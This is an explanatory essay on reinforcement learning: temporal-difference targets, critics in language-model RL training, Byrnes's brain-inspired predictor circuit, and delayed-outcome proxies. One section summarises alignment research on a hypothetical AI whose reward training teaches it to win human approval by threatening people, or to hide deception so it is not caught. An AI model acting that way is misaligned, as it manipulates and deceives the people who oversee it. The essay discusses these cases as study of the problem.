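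new Δ ≤ (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) × √(3 ln(n/p)/m) + γⁿ × old Δ.

The first term covers noise in the n observed rewards, and it grows with n. The second is the error in the old estimates, which the discount shrinks by γⁿ. For γ = 0.9, m = 3,000, p = 0.1 and an initial error of 1, the values that Kearns and Singh used for their own curves, the bound works out as follows:

| Rewards in each target (n) | After 1 phase | After 5 phases | After 40 phases |
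|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Each column has a different winner. Long targets cut the error fast but level off early, and short targets take longer to reach a lower floor. Kearns and Singh therefore recommend starting with a large n, or a λ near 1, and reducing it as learning proceeds. (The brain-inspired rule in the next section makes a similar change all at once, and in the opposite direction.)

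The value estimate V starts out as a guess, so even a noisy return is more informative. After many phases, V summarises thousands of returns and can be more reliable than the latest batch. In that case, the later returns are still right on average, but V's early estimate has less error.

Kearns and Singh tested this on a ring of five states, where the agent moved one state clockwise with probability 0.95 and otherwise stayed put. Two neighbouring states gave rewards of +1 and −1, and the rest gave 0. Averaged over 5,000 runs, the error settled faster but at a higher level when n was larger, as the bound predicts, and a decreasing schedule for n beat every fixed value. However, they built that schedule from error curves they had already measured, which required knowing the true values. An agent without those values would have to rely on the bound or guess when to switch.

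Pan and Schölkopf (2026) point out in *On the Variance of Temporal Difference Learning and its Reduction* that the bound also ignores two sources of noise: the random choice of states at which the n-step returns end, and the noise already in the old estimates. An agent that starts with perfect estimates makes them worse with its first TD update, because it mixes in random rewards. They prove that the variance of TD estimates still eventually falls to that of Monte Carlo estimates or below, for any n. In their comparison, several short updates in a row never have more variance than one long update that uses the same number of samples.

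Their explanation is that bootstrapping pools data across episodes. In the eight-episode example, TD improves its estimate of A by using the seven episodes that started in B. If every visit to B had come through A, TD would have no extra data to use, and the two rules would agree. The proofs cover a fixed policy with a separate table entry for each state.

The advice to trust observation first differs from the earlier calculation, where TD won with little data and Monte Carlo won with a lot, because the errors in V have different causes. Kearns and Singh assume that V starts out uninformed. Further learning removes that error, so the agent should move towards its expectations over time. In the milder two-state case, the error comes from treating two kinds of visit to B as the same state. No amount of learning removes it, so the agent should move towards observed returns instead. In practice,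 the agent may not know which kind of error it has.

### Weights from the variance of each target

Kearns and Singh's schedule changes λ over time but keeps the geometric weights of the λ-return. Konidaris, Niekum and Thomas (2011), in *TDγ*, identified the assumptions behind those weights. They treated the n-step returns as estimates of the same true return and weighted each by the inverse of its variance. This gives the λ-return if the estimates are independent and normally distributed around the true return, and their variance grows by a factor of 1/λ with every step. At λ = 0.5, for example, the variance would have to double with each additional reward.

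They replaced the third assumption. Each extra step adds one more TD error to the target, discounted according to its distance. If those errors all have about the same variance, the variance of the n-step return is proportional to

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … + γ²⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾.

The weights are the reciprocals of these sums, scaled to add up to 1, so there is no λ to choose. On the undiscounted drive home, the variance grows linearly, so the weights are in the ratio 1 : 1/2 : 1/3 : 1/4 : 1/5. The target for the office estimate becomes 39.5 minutes.

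Konidaris and colleagues tested this rule on five standard problems. On four of them, including a grid maze and a car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill, it had a lower error than the λ-return at every λ they tried. On the fifth, a chain of five states, the λ-return with the best λ did slightly better. They used the best learning rate for each method, so the comparison doesn't depend on a rate that happened to favor one of them. The main drawback is that the agent must store the whole episode before it can compute the weights. A less demanding version that stops after a fixed number of steps did at least as well, perhaps because very long n-step returns are nearly identical and the full rule counts them as separate evidence.

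The first assumption is weak because two n-step returns from the same state share most of their rewards, so their errors are correlated. The previous section showed how far such correlation can shift the best weights. *Policy Evaluation Using the Ω-Return* (Thomas, Niekum and colleagues, 2015) presents a successor method that takes the correlations into account. The method is hard to compute exactly, but an approximation did better than both earlier averages on a variety of problems.

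The second assumption may matter more when an agent's value estimate is bad. Konidaris and colleagues acknowledge that only the full return is correct on average. If V is far too high everywhere, the one-step target is too high by nearly as much, but it still gets the largest weight because its variance is low.

### A reward at the end of a long answer

This problem becomes severe in language model training. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. An automatic checker scores only the finished answer, so every reward before the last token is 0, and developers usually set γ to 1. A second network, the critic, supplies V, its forecast of the final score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses GAE to compute an advantage for each token, then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely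 while limiting how far the model changes at each update.

The usual λ of 0.95 comes from simulated robots and Atari games, where rewards arrive throughout an episode. In a 1,000-token answer, the final reward has a direct weight of only about 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁻²³, at the first token. About 95% of the weight falls on targets that end in a value estimate within 60 tokens. The correctness of the answer can therefore affect the first token's update only through the critic.

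*Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the bias from bootstrapping after K tokens shrinks in proportion to γᴷ, in line with the bound above. When γ = 1, as it is here, that factor stays at 1 for any K, so a longer target reduces the bias only if the critic is more accurate further into the answer or the target reaches the real reward.

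In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) examined what happens when the critic is wrong. CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. In their runs, ordinary PPO made the model worse soon after training began, and its answers became much shorter. The checker was unlikely to favour short answers, so they looked at the advantages and found them inflated for tokens early in an answer.

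Yuan and colleagues traced this to the common shortcut of starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score complete answers, and it tends to score unfinished text lower the more of it is missing. When it is used as a critic, its forecast V therefore rises along the answer even when the reasoning isn't improving. Each rise counts as a positive TD error. If V rises by 0.001 per token, an early token gains about 0.02 in advantage at λ = 0.95, while tokens near the end gain less because fewer rises remain. According to Yuan and colleagues, this bias towards early tokens trained the model to write shorter answers.

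The remedy, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), has two parts. Before the main training, it holds the model fixed, lets it generate answers, and trains the critic on the final scores alone (λ = 1). Throughout the main training, it keeps λ at 1 for the critic's targets, so that the final score reaches every token without decay, but uses a lower λ for the model's advantages.

VC-PPO was tested by training a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5, mainly on mathematics. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, PPO solved 5.6% at the first attempt and VC-PPO solved 41.9%. GRPO, a rival method without a critic, solved 35.8%. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO solved 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6 to 49.0, compares PPO at the shorter limit with VC-PPO at the longer one. Outside mathematics, the advantage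 over GRPO largely disappeared. GRPO was slightly ahead on a set of graduate-level science questions, with 49.4% to VC-PPO's 48.8%.

Further runs varied the model's λ while keeping the critic's at 1. Accuracy on AIME was only 29.4% when the model's λ was also 1, so that it learned purely from final scores. Giving the critic some influence raised accuracy to 41.9% at λ = 0.99, 41.3% at 0.95 and 34.3% at 0.9. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a critic tolerates noise better because it fits an average to many outcomes, whereas noise in the advantages directly disturbs the model's behaviour.

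Two of the paper's claims need qualification. It argues mathematically that any value estimate can go into the advantage without adding bias. This is true of the V(sₜ) that GAE subtracts, which cancels on average. But when λ is below 1, other value estimates remain in the n-step returns, and their errors can still bias the model's updates. The experiments also don't isolate the benefit of the critic's higher λ. The run labelled as lacking separate λ values has the same AIME score as the run with λ = 1 for both networks, so it probably shows the effect of setting the model's λ too high. No reported run uses a pretrained critic with λ = 0.95 for its targets.

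### Better critics, and training without one

Later work has kept the critic's λ at 1 and changed the rest. VAPO, a follow-up to VC-PPO, ties the model's λ to the answer's length T. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, use this rule in the form

λ = 1 − 1/(1.5T).

The final reward then reaches the first token with a weight of about 0.51, whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or 20,000. Shen and colleagues also found that the earlier pretraining gave the critic few examples of answers that were both long and correct, because a single starting model rarely produces them. They instead pool answers from models of different strengths.

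*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that pretraining and λ = 1 were not enough for the critic to learn useful values. Its alternative is a critic that writes out its reasoning about a partial answer before giving a forecast.

Many developers avoid the difficulty by dropping the critic. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) gives the usual reason, that learned values reduce variance but can be highly biased on reasoning tasks. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's score with the group's average. Suppose two of eight answers are right, with scores of +1 for right and −1 for wrong. The average is −0.5, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5, before any rescaling. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a sound step in a failed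 answer gets the same penalty as the mistake that made it fail. GRPO also has to wait for the slowest answer in each group before it can compute the advantages.

Other methods give tokens different credit without a separate critic. VinePPO makes Monte Carlo estimates at points within an answer by generating several new endings from each point and averaging their scores. This requires no learned forecast, but the model has to generate a lot of extra text. *VIMPO* (2026) infers values from how far the model's token probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy. It anchors these values to the group's average score at the start of the answer and to zero at the end.

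*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the final reward among the tokens according to the attention the reward model gave each one. The shares add up to the original reward, so the best complete answer stays the same. In the paper's experiments, training became faster and more stable. But attention only indicates which tokens influenced the score, and a token can receive attention without having made the answer good or bad.

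Shen and colleagues compared their critic with an updated version of GRPO. Averaged over their benchmarks, a 35-billion-parameter model scored 80.5 with the critic and 76.4 without it, and a 397-billion-parameter model scored 87.3 and 85.1. The comparison is cleaner for the larger model because the critic also helped choose the training prompts for the 35-billion-parameter model. The critic helped more when the model wrote only one answer per prompt. In that setting, the 35-billion-parameter model scored 80.9 with the critic, compared with 70.4 and 67.4 for two methods without critics, both of which improved at first and then declined. On one of the small models, however, a method without a critic scored slightly higher, 30.4 to 29.8.

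To choose prompts, Shen and colleagues combine the critic's forecast with actual results. If the critic predicts a success rate of q, and the model has since solved a prompt S times in N attempts, the estimated success rate is

(S + cq)/(N + c).

The constant c makes the forecast count as much as c real attempts. With c = 4 and a forecast of 0.8, two successes in eight attempts bring the estimate down to 0.43. The estimate for a new prompt starts at the forecast and depends more on results as attempts accumulate, the reverse of Kearns and Singh's schedule. Starting with the forecast makes sense because the critic has already learned from thousands of other prompts, so its forecast for a new one is better than an uninformed guess. Shen and colleagues also let S and N decay over time because the model keeps changing.

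## Switching between a prediction and sensory ground truth

The update rules so far shift gradually between expectation and observation, if they shift at all. But some evidence is direct enough to justify an abrupt change. An animal waiting for a meal can only predict it, but no longer needs the prediction once the food is in its mouth. Steven Byrnes has proposed a brain circuit, which he calls a long-term predictor, that relies on a learned prediction until hard-wired circuitry gets direct evidence. That evidence then replaces the prediction completely.

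### The predictor, the circuit and the switch

A short-term predictor learns to turn signals about the animal's surroundings, plans and thoughts, which Byrnes calls the context, into a number. It learns by comparing that number with a supervisory signal that arrives, say, 0.3 seconds later. A second circuit, which is genetically hardwired and doesn't learn, controls a switch that selects the source of the supervisory signal.

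In Byrnes's main example, the number is the rate at which the body should produce digestive enzymes. Most of the time the switch is in "defer-to-predictor" mode. The body follows the prediction, and the same prediction goes back to the predictor as its training target. In two situations, the hard-wired circuit overrides it. If the animal is eating and has too few enzymes, the circuit orders more. If production has continued for a long time and no food has arrived, the circuit orders a stop. Either way, the order becomes the training target. (Byrnes stresses that this is a toy example and that he knows nothing about real enzymes.)

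The predictor learns from both overrides in the same way, even though the evidence for one is weaker. Food in the mouth is observed directly, whereas the stop order is only an inference from the absence of food, and a meal may still be on its way.

### How a short-term predictor learns to look far ahead

Several of Byrnes's readers wondered how a predictor that looks 0.3 seconds ahead could anticipate a meal ten minutes away. Suppose the context stays the same for those ten minutes and the prediction is 0.8. In defer-to-predictor mode, the target 0.3 seconds later is also 0.8, so the error is zero and the predictor doesn't change. The same would be true of 0.2 or any other constant, so without overrides, training doesn't favour a good prediction over a bad one.

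If an override of 0 arrives when the prediction is 0.8, the error is −0.8, and a learning rate of 0.5 lowers the prediction to 0.4. A second override of 0 lowers it to 0.2. Because the predictor computes its output from the context, it can't lower its output for the last 0.3 seconds without also lowering it for the previous ten minutes. When the same context returns a week later, the lower prediction applies from the start. A constant prediction has no error in either mode only if it equals the next override. If overrides vary, the prediction settles at their average, which is 0.8 when four in five are 1 and the rest are 0.

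If the context changes without an override, the new prediction becomes the target for the old one. For example, when the smell of food raises the prediction from 0.2 to 0.6, the prediction for the context just before the smell rises to 0.4. This is an ordinary TD update, and the whole circuit is equivalent to TD learning without discounting, where each override ends an episode and supplies its only reward. The guarantees for TD learning therefore apply if the predictor keeps a separate estimate for each context, every context eventually leads to an override, and the predictions don't affect which overrides occur. In a context that never leads to an override, a wrong prediction can last indefinitely.

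Byrnes finds a possible real-life example in a book by psychotherapy writer David Burns. In high school, Burns wanted to join a stage crew but was afraid of heights. His drama teacher had him stand at the top of a 12-foot ladder until the fear went away. He was terrified for about 15 minutes, then suddenly felt fine, and afterwards he loved working near the ceiling. In Byrnes's account, the context on the ladder was almost constant, so the fear predictors kept producing the same output and the brainstem kept using it. Eventually a hard-wired circuit forced the body back to calm because nothing was happening, which gave the predictors a large error to learn from.

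The anecdote fits the circuit, but it also fits other explanations of why fear fades with exposure. If Byrnes is right, the override came from a time limit rather than from evidence that the ladder was safe, so it could also have calmed Burns on a ladder with a cracked rung.

### Motivation on the way to a reward

Byrnes uses the same circuit to explain decisions, where the number is valence, meaning how good or bad the current thought or plan seems. For example, someone feels cold, thinks of a cosy sweater upstairs and spends 30 seconds going to get it. Until the sweater is on, the brainstem has no direct evidence of anything good, but the person keeps going because the predicted valence is positive and the hard-wired circuit defers to it. Once the sweater is on, its warmth and softness produce a positive override.

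The walk to get the sweater lasts 100 time steps of 0.3 seconds each. If TD learning kept a separate estimate for each step, it would need a hundred trips before the reward affected the estimate at the start. Byrnes answers that the thought "I'm getting my sweater" is part of the context throughout the walk. If the prediction depends mainly on that thought, a single override changes the prediction for the whole walk. He argues that people can plan a holiday a month ahead in the same way, without having taken millions of holidays.

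This shortcut is less accurate if the sweater is sometimes in the wash. The same thought then precedes both good and bad trips, so the prediction settles between the two. This problem also arose in the previous section, when the learner treated two kinds of visit to B as one state. To tell the trips apart, the predictor needs another part of the context that differs between them, such as a memory of doing the laundry.

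### Partial trust in the senses

The all-or-nothing switch is a simplification. Byrnes thinks the brain probably uses something closer to a weighted average, with weights that it can adjust. Let g be the sensory evidence, p the prediction and w the weight on the senses, between 0 and 1. The target is then

w·g + (1 − w)·p.

Subtracting the current prediction p gives the error,

w(g − p),

and at a learning rate of α the update becomes

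new p = p + αw(g − p).

When the context doesn't change, trust in the senses therefore acts as a learning rate. With p = 0.8, g = 0 and α = 0.5, full trust (w = 1) lowers the prediction to 0.4, as before. A weight of 0.5 lowers it to 0.6, a weight of 0.1 lowers it only to 0.76, and a weight of 0 leaves it unchanged, so the predictor learns nothing.

A constant w changes how fast the prediction moves but not where it ends up. If g is always 0, the prediction approaches 0 for any w above zero. At w = 0.1 it takes 14 updates to get halfway, compared with one at full trust. Low trust therefore smooths out noise but only delays the effect of a bias.

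If w varies, it also changes where the prediction settles, which is then the average of g weighted by w. Suppose half the readings are 1 and get a weight of 0.9, while the other half are 0 and get a weight of 0.1. The prediction settles at 0.9, although the plain average is 0.5. This is an improvement if the zeros come from a faulty sense. If they are accurate but the circuit gives less weight to bad outcomes, the weighting biases the prediction.

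In a changing context, with p′ as the next prediction, the error has two parts:

w(g − p) + (1 − w)(p′ − p).

The first part corrects the prediction using the senses, and the second is the usual TD update towards the next prediction.

### The next reward or the sum of rewards

The switch also changes what a value estimate means. The textbook TD target adds each reward to the next prediction, whereas an override in Byrnes's circuit replaces that prediction. His estimate therefore approaches the next override alone, not the sum of all future rewards. Without discounting, the two rules value the start of a plan as follows:

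| What follows | Switch (next override) | Summation (all rewards) |
|---|---|---|
| One reward of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two rewards of 1, one after the other | 1 | 2 |
| A reward of 1, then a penalty of 10 | 1 | −9 |
| Pain of −1 per second for 20 seconds | −1 | −20 |
| Pain of −1 per second for 40 seconds | −1 | −40 |

With two rewards of 1, summation values the plan at 2 before the first reward and at 1 between them. The switch values it at 1 both times, so a learner that relied on this number alone would be indifferent between one reward and two. The distinction disappears if there is only one reward. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, receives a single score at the end of each game, so both rules would give the same values. They differ only in how they describe the earlier moves. Under summation those moves have a reward of 0, and under the switch they have no reward signal at all. (An override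 of 0 would erase the prediction, whereas adding a reward of 0 leaves it alone.)

Byrnes thinks brains are closer to the switch. When he stubs his toe, it sometimes hurts for 20 seconds and sometimes for 40, but he doesn't think of the longer pain as twice as bad, and five minutes later he can't remember which it was. A related finding in psychology, the peak-end rule, is that memories of an experience depend mostly on its most intense moment and its end.

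One objection is that a learner with a switch seems unable to plan past the next reward. Byrnes replies with the example of a jelly bean that tastes good now but will cause a monster to bite off his arm tomorrow. He wouldn't eat it, because thinking about tomorrow makes the whole plan seem bad. This works if he foresees the monster. If he doesn't, the switch keeps the jelly bean's value at 1 no matter how often the bite follows, while a learner that uses summation can eventually learn from experience to avoid it. A learner with a switch therefore depends more on its knowledge of the world to connect actions to distant consequences.

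Identifying the brain's rule from behaviour alone would be hard because, as Byrnes points out, each rule can produce the same behaviour as the other if rewards can depend on the value estimate. For example, a summation learner that receives g − p′ as its reward has a target of (g − p′) + p′ = g, the same target that the switch produces. An experimenter would have to know the innate reward signal to tell the rules apart.

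### When the next thought is irrelevant

TD learning treats whatever comes next as evidence about what came before, which isn't always reasonable. Byrnes imagines doing maths homework and wondering whether to take the square root of both sides of an equation. A fifth of a second later, a phone alarm reminds him to leave for an appointment. If the square-root idea has a valence of 0.6 and the appointment one of −0.4, a TD update with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers the idea's valence to 0.1, even though the alarm has no bearing on whether the idea was good.

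Byrnes proposes setting the learning rate to zero at that moment, so the idea keeps its valence of 0.6 and still seems promising when he returns to it. He calls this "TD learning with sporadic power outages" and thinks something like it must happen in the brain, because people can leave a half-finished plan and come back to it. He suggests the mechanism may be a brief pause in certain cells of the striatum, a brain region important for learning from reward. The reflex that turns our attention to something new can trigger this pause.

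It is hard to tell whether a startling event is an interruption or a consequence of one's own action. A loud bang attracts attention whether it comes from the street or from a plug that someone has just wired. If the brain skipped the learning update after every startling event, it would ignore the bang from the plug, which is excellent evidence about the wiring. The Pearce–Hall rule instead speeds up learning after a surprise. Pausing learning is useful only if the brain can judge what caused the surprise, which a reflex that responds to anything new can't do.

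### Rare overrides and unstable loops

A critic in the comments argued that overrides might be too rare for the predictor to learn much from them. If overrides occur for one second a week, the predictor gets ground truth for one second in about 600,000. It then needs a high learning rate to learn within a lifetime, but high rates can make a feedback loop unstable. The critic also noted that in defer-to-predictor mode, a prediction that repeats exactly every 0.3 seconds would have zero error, just as a constant prediction would.

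Byrnes agreed about the zero error but doubted that such oscillations would arise. When the context doesn't change, a predictor's output changes only if its parameters do, and those can change slowly. He added that slow learning doesn't mean slow reactions. A golfer may need to be hit many times to learn when to flinch, but will then flinch quickly. The critic replied that people don't get hit often enough for very slow learning to work, and that they often learn from a handful of experiences.

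Byrnes had two answers to this. First, overrides can last several seconds, as when Burns stayed on the ladder for a while after he calmed down. If the error shrinks with a time constant of 4 seconds, an 8-second override removes 86% of it, compared with 7% for a 0.3-second override. Second, the brain can replay an important memory, perhaps ten times over the next day. At a learning rate of 0.05, one experience and ten replays remove 43% of the error instead of 5%. These answers make learning from rare overrides plausible, but each replay repeats the noise in the original reading, so replay can make the brain overconfident about a fluke.

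Another commenter questioned whether the circuit predicts the next override. An animal between meals correctly produces few enzymes, even though the next override will probably be an order for more. Byrnes replied by looking at where learning settles. Suppose every override is either 0 or 10, and at a prediction of 2, 90% of them are 0. Their average is 1, so training lowers the prediction. The animal then produces fewer enzymes, and overrides of 0 become less common. At a prediction of 1.7, 83% of overrides are 0 and 17% are 10. Their average is 1.7, so the prediction stays there.

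He admitted that "prediction" may be a slightly dubious word for an output that affects what it predicts. If overrides occur mainly when the prediction is wrong, they also give the learner a biased sample of the ground truth, as in the shop's survey, where unhappy buyers were much more likely to respond.

Byrnes also says that he has only run through the algorithm in his head, not simulated it, although he is optimistic that its general behaviour is right. The equivalence with TD learning supports his optimism in simple cases, but it doesn't show what happens when contexts share features, predictions influence overrides and updates sometimes pause. In the brain, all three would presumably occur together.

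### What the brain evidence supports

Byrnes places most of the predictors in the striatum and parts of the amygdala, and the hard-wired circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Dopamine neurons carry the supervisory signal, or perhaps the prediction error, back to the predictors. He expects dozens to hundreds of these loops, each for a different reaction, such as goosebumps, freezing or the release of a stress hormone. As support, he cites an experiment in which two small groups of amygdala cells responded in very different situations and connected to different targets. The result is consistent with specialised predictors but doesn't show how the cells learn. Byrnes says he doesn't have very solid evidence either way.

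The closest published model he has found, though not a perfect match, is by Lee and colleagues (2024). In the classic theory, all dopamine neurons broadcast the same TD error. But in an experiment where mice ran through a virtual maze and had to turn towards the side with more towers, the neurons responded to different things during the run, such as the mouse's position or the side on which a tower appeared. Their responses to the reward were much more alike. Lee and colleagues suggest that each neuron computes part of the error from certain features of the situation. They trained a neural network on the same task and found a similar pattern. The mouse data also matched their prediction that neurons sensitive to towers on one side respond more strongly when a new tower makes success more likely.

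These results support the idea that different dopamine neurons carry different teaching signals, but they don't test the switch. In the model, the shares add up to an ordinary TD error based on the sum of rewards, and sensory evidence never replaces a prediction. The shares also belong to a single value estimate, whereas most of Byrnes's loops predict separate bodily reactions.

Even the varied teaching signals have other possible explanations. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* reports visual responses in dopamine neurons that connect to one part of the striatum. Lee and colleagues' model predicts these responses, but they could instead come from the superior colliculus, a midbrain area that processes vision.

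*Explaining Dopamine through Prediction Errors and Beyond* (Gershman, Assad et al., 2024) calls the original prediction-error theory "probably too simple", partly because dopamine ramps up as an animal approaches a reward. The basic switch doesn't obviously explain this either. A trained predictor should already output the value of the next override when the animal sets out, so neither its output nor its error should rise on the way. Growing certainty about the reward, or discounting, could produce a ramp, but Byrnes leaves discounting out of his version.

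A commenter on an earlier version of the proposal worried that it could fit almost any correlation between dopamine neurons and behaviour, which would make it hard to refute. Byrnes agreed that the passage had problems and said he had meant it to contrast with the older theory of a single dopamine signal.

### When ground truth is also wrong

Food in the mouth is hard to mistake, so it makes sense for the enzyme circuit to let the override win. Byrnes (2025) considers less trustworthy ground truth in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay about a hypothetical AI that learns in the way he thinks brains do. The AI has a reward function that serves as ground truth, and TD learning shapes its desires to match. With more training, its desires also match the function's mistakes. If human approval counts as reward, for example, the AI may learn to get approval by threatening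 people. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. (States in which the sensory evidence itself is corrupt are a later subject.)

The designers could stop updating the AI's desires while letting it continue to learn facts about the world. But stopping early works only if the AI learns the intended desire first and the mistakes later. Suppose an action has a true reward of 0.3, but the reward function gives it 0.8. At a learning rate of 0.1, an estimate that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.29 after three updates, which would be a good time to stop. An estimate that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.53 on the first update and moves further from 0.3 with each update after that.

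Byrnes thinks the second case is realistic. If people get annoyed when they catch the AI misleading them, it could learn either to avoid misleading people or to avoid getting caught. He expects it to learn the latter first, because the annoyance follows directly from getting caught. One commenter doubted that a capable AI would value avoiding detection for its own sake, and thought it would more likely hide deception as a means to another goal. Byrnes saw no reason to rule out either possibility.

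He is more hopeful about pausing only some updates, and sees human compassion as an example. In his account, part of the brain learns to recognise other people with help from innate detectors for things like faces and voices. When nobody is present, this part stops learning but keeps working, so people can still feel compassion for an absent friend. If it kept learning, they might discover that harming absent friends has no unpleasant consequences, and gradually stop caring about them. Pausing learning in this way amounts to setting w, the weight on the senses, to zero when the senses provide no useful information.

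The same mechanism can preserve a mistake. If just thinking about a spider causes a strong bodily reaction, and that reaction serves as its own training target, encounters with harmless spiders may never correct the fear. Byrnes connects this to what the blogger Scott Alexander calls a "trapped prior", a belief strong enough to prevent the experiences that should change it.

Stopping too early, or under-sculpting, can also leave an AI's goals half-formed. Which desires it keeps may depend on the order of its early experiences, or even on chance. Byrnes considers it a larger problem that desires refer to vague concepts such as "human flourishing", whose usual meanings can conflict in new situations. A person can then keep thinking and consult their innate reactions, but an AI with frozen desires and no human-like instincts can't, so it might form a preference more or less at random, do nothing,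 or become indifferent.

Some readers thought that Byrnes underestimated current language models. One guessed that Claude Opus 4's moral judgements were closer than most people's to what Byrnes would conclude after a day's reflection. Another argued that much of human morality comes from culture and explicit reasoning, which an AI can learn from text. Byrnes responded that he might have been thinking about part of this argument wrongly. He considers today's language models basically fine, mainly because they learn by imitating people. But he expects future systems to depend much more on reinforcement learning, so the disagreement is partly about which kind of AI people will build.

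Another commenter pointed out that "under" and "over" suggest a happy medium, although an AI can have both problems at once. Under the graded rule, an AI might put too much weight on ground truth where the reward function is wrong and too little where it is right. No single value of w would fix both, so the weight has to vary with the reliability of the evidence in each situation. In Byrnes's account of compassion, evolution supplied faces and voices as a rough test of reliability. He has no equivalent for AI, and says the essay offers a clearer view of the problem but no plan.

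## Early proxies for a delayed outcome

Shops and hospitals can check how reliable an early signal is, because their records include past cases with both the early measurement and the final outcome. If the two usually agree, the early measurement can serve as a proxy for an outcome that takes weeks or years to arrive, although a proxy that correlates well with the outcome can still favour the wrong action.

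### Bandits and the surrogacy condition

Much of the research on proxies concerns bandit problems, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. In each round, the learner chooses one of several actions, called arms, and sees only that action's result. Its choice does not affect later rounds. The shop's assistant faces a bandit problem with two arms, products A and B. In a contextual bandit, the learner also gets some information before it chooses, such as the customer's past purchases.

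A proxy can stand in for the outcome if it meets the surrogacy condition: once the learner knows the proxy, knowing the action as well doesn't improve its forecast of the outcome. For an action a, a proxy s and an outcome y,

P(y | s, a) = P(y | s).

Suppose the shop's customers rate the advice by clicking "pleased" or "displeased", and 80% are pleased with A and 60% with B. Under the surrogacy condition, pleased buyers of A would be as well off after a month, on average, as pleased buyers of B, and the same would hold for displeased buyers.

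The shop could then use past sales to turn clicks into forecasts. Susan Athey and colleagues proposed a general method for this called the surrogate index. The index is the average outcome in past data among people with the same proxy readings, and it can combine several proxies into one number. If pleased buyers of other products reported 0.7 on average and displeased buyers 0.2, the index for A is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60, and the index for B is 0.50. The shop has these forecasts on the first day instead of after a month.

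### The surrogate paradox

The condition fails if a product affects the outcome in ways that the click misses. The following figures fit the original example, in which the average outcome was 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B:

| Product | Share pleased | Outcome if pleased | Outcome if displeased | Average outcome | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 60% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

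For both products, pleased buyers end up better off than displeased ones, so clicks and outcomes are positively correlated. But switching customers from B to A raises the share who are pleased while halving the average outcome, an example of the surrogate paradox. Subtracting an average bias from the index wouldn't help, because the index is 0.30 too high for A and 0.10 too low for B.

The best-known medical example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), in which drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack also raised deaths. Suppressing these heartbeats had seemed a reasonable proxy for survival because they are a sign of higher risk. A doctor who judged the drugs by heart recordings alone would have continued to prescribe them.

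*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the paradox in a simulation where the proxy was the outcome plus a boost that was largest for the worst arm. The correlation between proxy and outcome was +0.77 across individual users but −1 across the arms' averages. A policy that maximised the proxy chose the worst arm, and its outcomes were 50% below those of random choice.

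Lee and colleagues also produced the paradox on public data about seven types of forest by giving rare types extra weight in training, a standard remedy for unbalanced data. Each forest type was an arm, a correct label was the outcome, and a classifier's confidence was the proxy. Without the extra weight, choosing the type with the highest confidence was 50% more accurate than always choosing the best single type. With weighting at strength 2, the same policy was 27% less accurate than always choosing the best single type, and at strength 4 it was 83% less accurate.

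At strength 2, the correlation across individual cases was still +0.32, so anyone using that check would have accepted the proxy. The correlation across arms was also positive, at +0.21, and turned negative only at strength 3. Comparing arms is the better test, but here it also did not reveal the early part of the decline.

### How much time a proxy can save

When the surrogacy condition holds, a proxy can remove much of the harm caused by delay. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a marketplace that predicts whether a customer will finish an ebook within 90 days. The proxy is how far the customer has read after one day. Let D be the delay, defined as the number of predictions the marketplace makes before it learns the outcome of the first one, and let N be the number of different books.

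A forecaster that ignores the proxy has to learn about each book from that book's own outcomes. If one new book after another becomes popular immediately, the forecaster makes D predictions about each before its first outcome arrives. Its regret, here the extra prediction error compared with the best possible forecaster, can therefore grow with D × N.

With the proxy, the forecaster can split the problem in two:

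P(finish | book) = sum over reading levels of P(finish | level) × P(level | book).

The first factor depends on slow outcomes, but it is the same for every book, so the forecaster waits for them only once. The forecaster must learn the second factor separately for each book, but the data for it arrive quickly. Its regret grows with D + N, where D is the delay and N is the number of books. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a delay of 1,000 predictions and 500 books gives 1,500 instead of 500,000.

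This gain depends on how the books arrive. If customers' choices come from a fixed mix of books, a forecaster's regret grows with D + N even without a proxy. D and N multiply when predictions about new books come in bursts, a pattern Mann and colleagues consider closer to a real marketplace.

The method was tested on about 8,300 software projects on GitHub. The task was to predict whether a project would receive at least three updates in three weeks, using the number in the first week as the proxy. Partway through, the data switched from quiet projects to busy ones. Forecasters that used the proxy recovered from the switch about two and a half weeks sooner than one that waited for outcomes.

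In a second test, on a marketplace, the proxy helped when new items appeared every day. When the mix of items was more stable, the simple split did worse than ignoring the proxy, because the outcome depended on the item as well as on the proxy. A third version, which adds a learned correction for each item, did about as well as the forecaster that ignored the proxy. In the shop, such a correction could eventually account for a pleased click being worth less for A than for B, but only after A's reports arrive.

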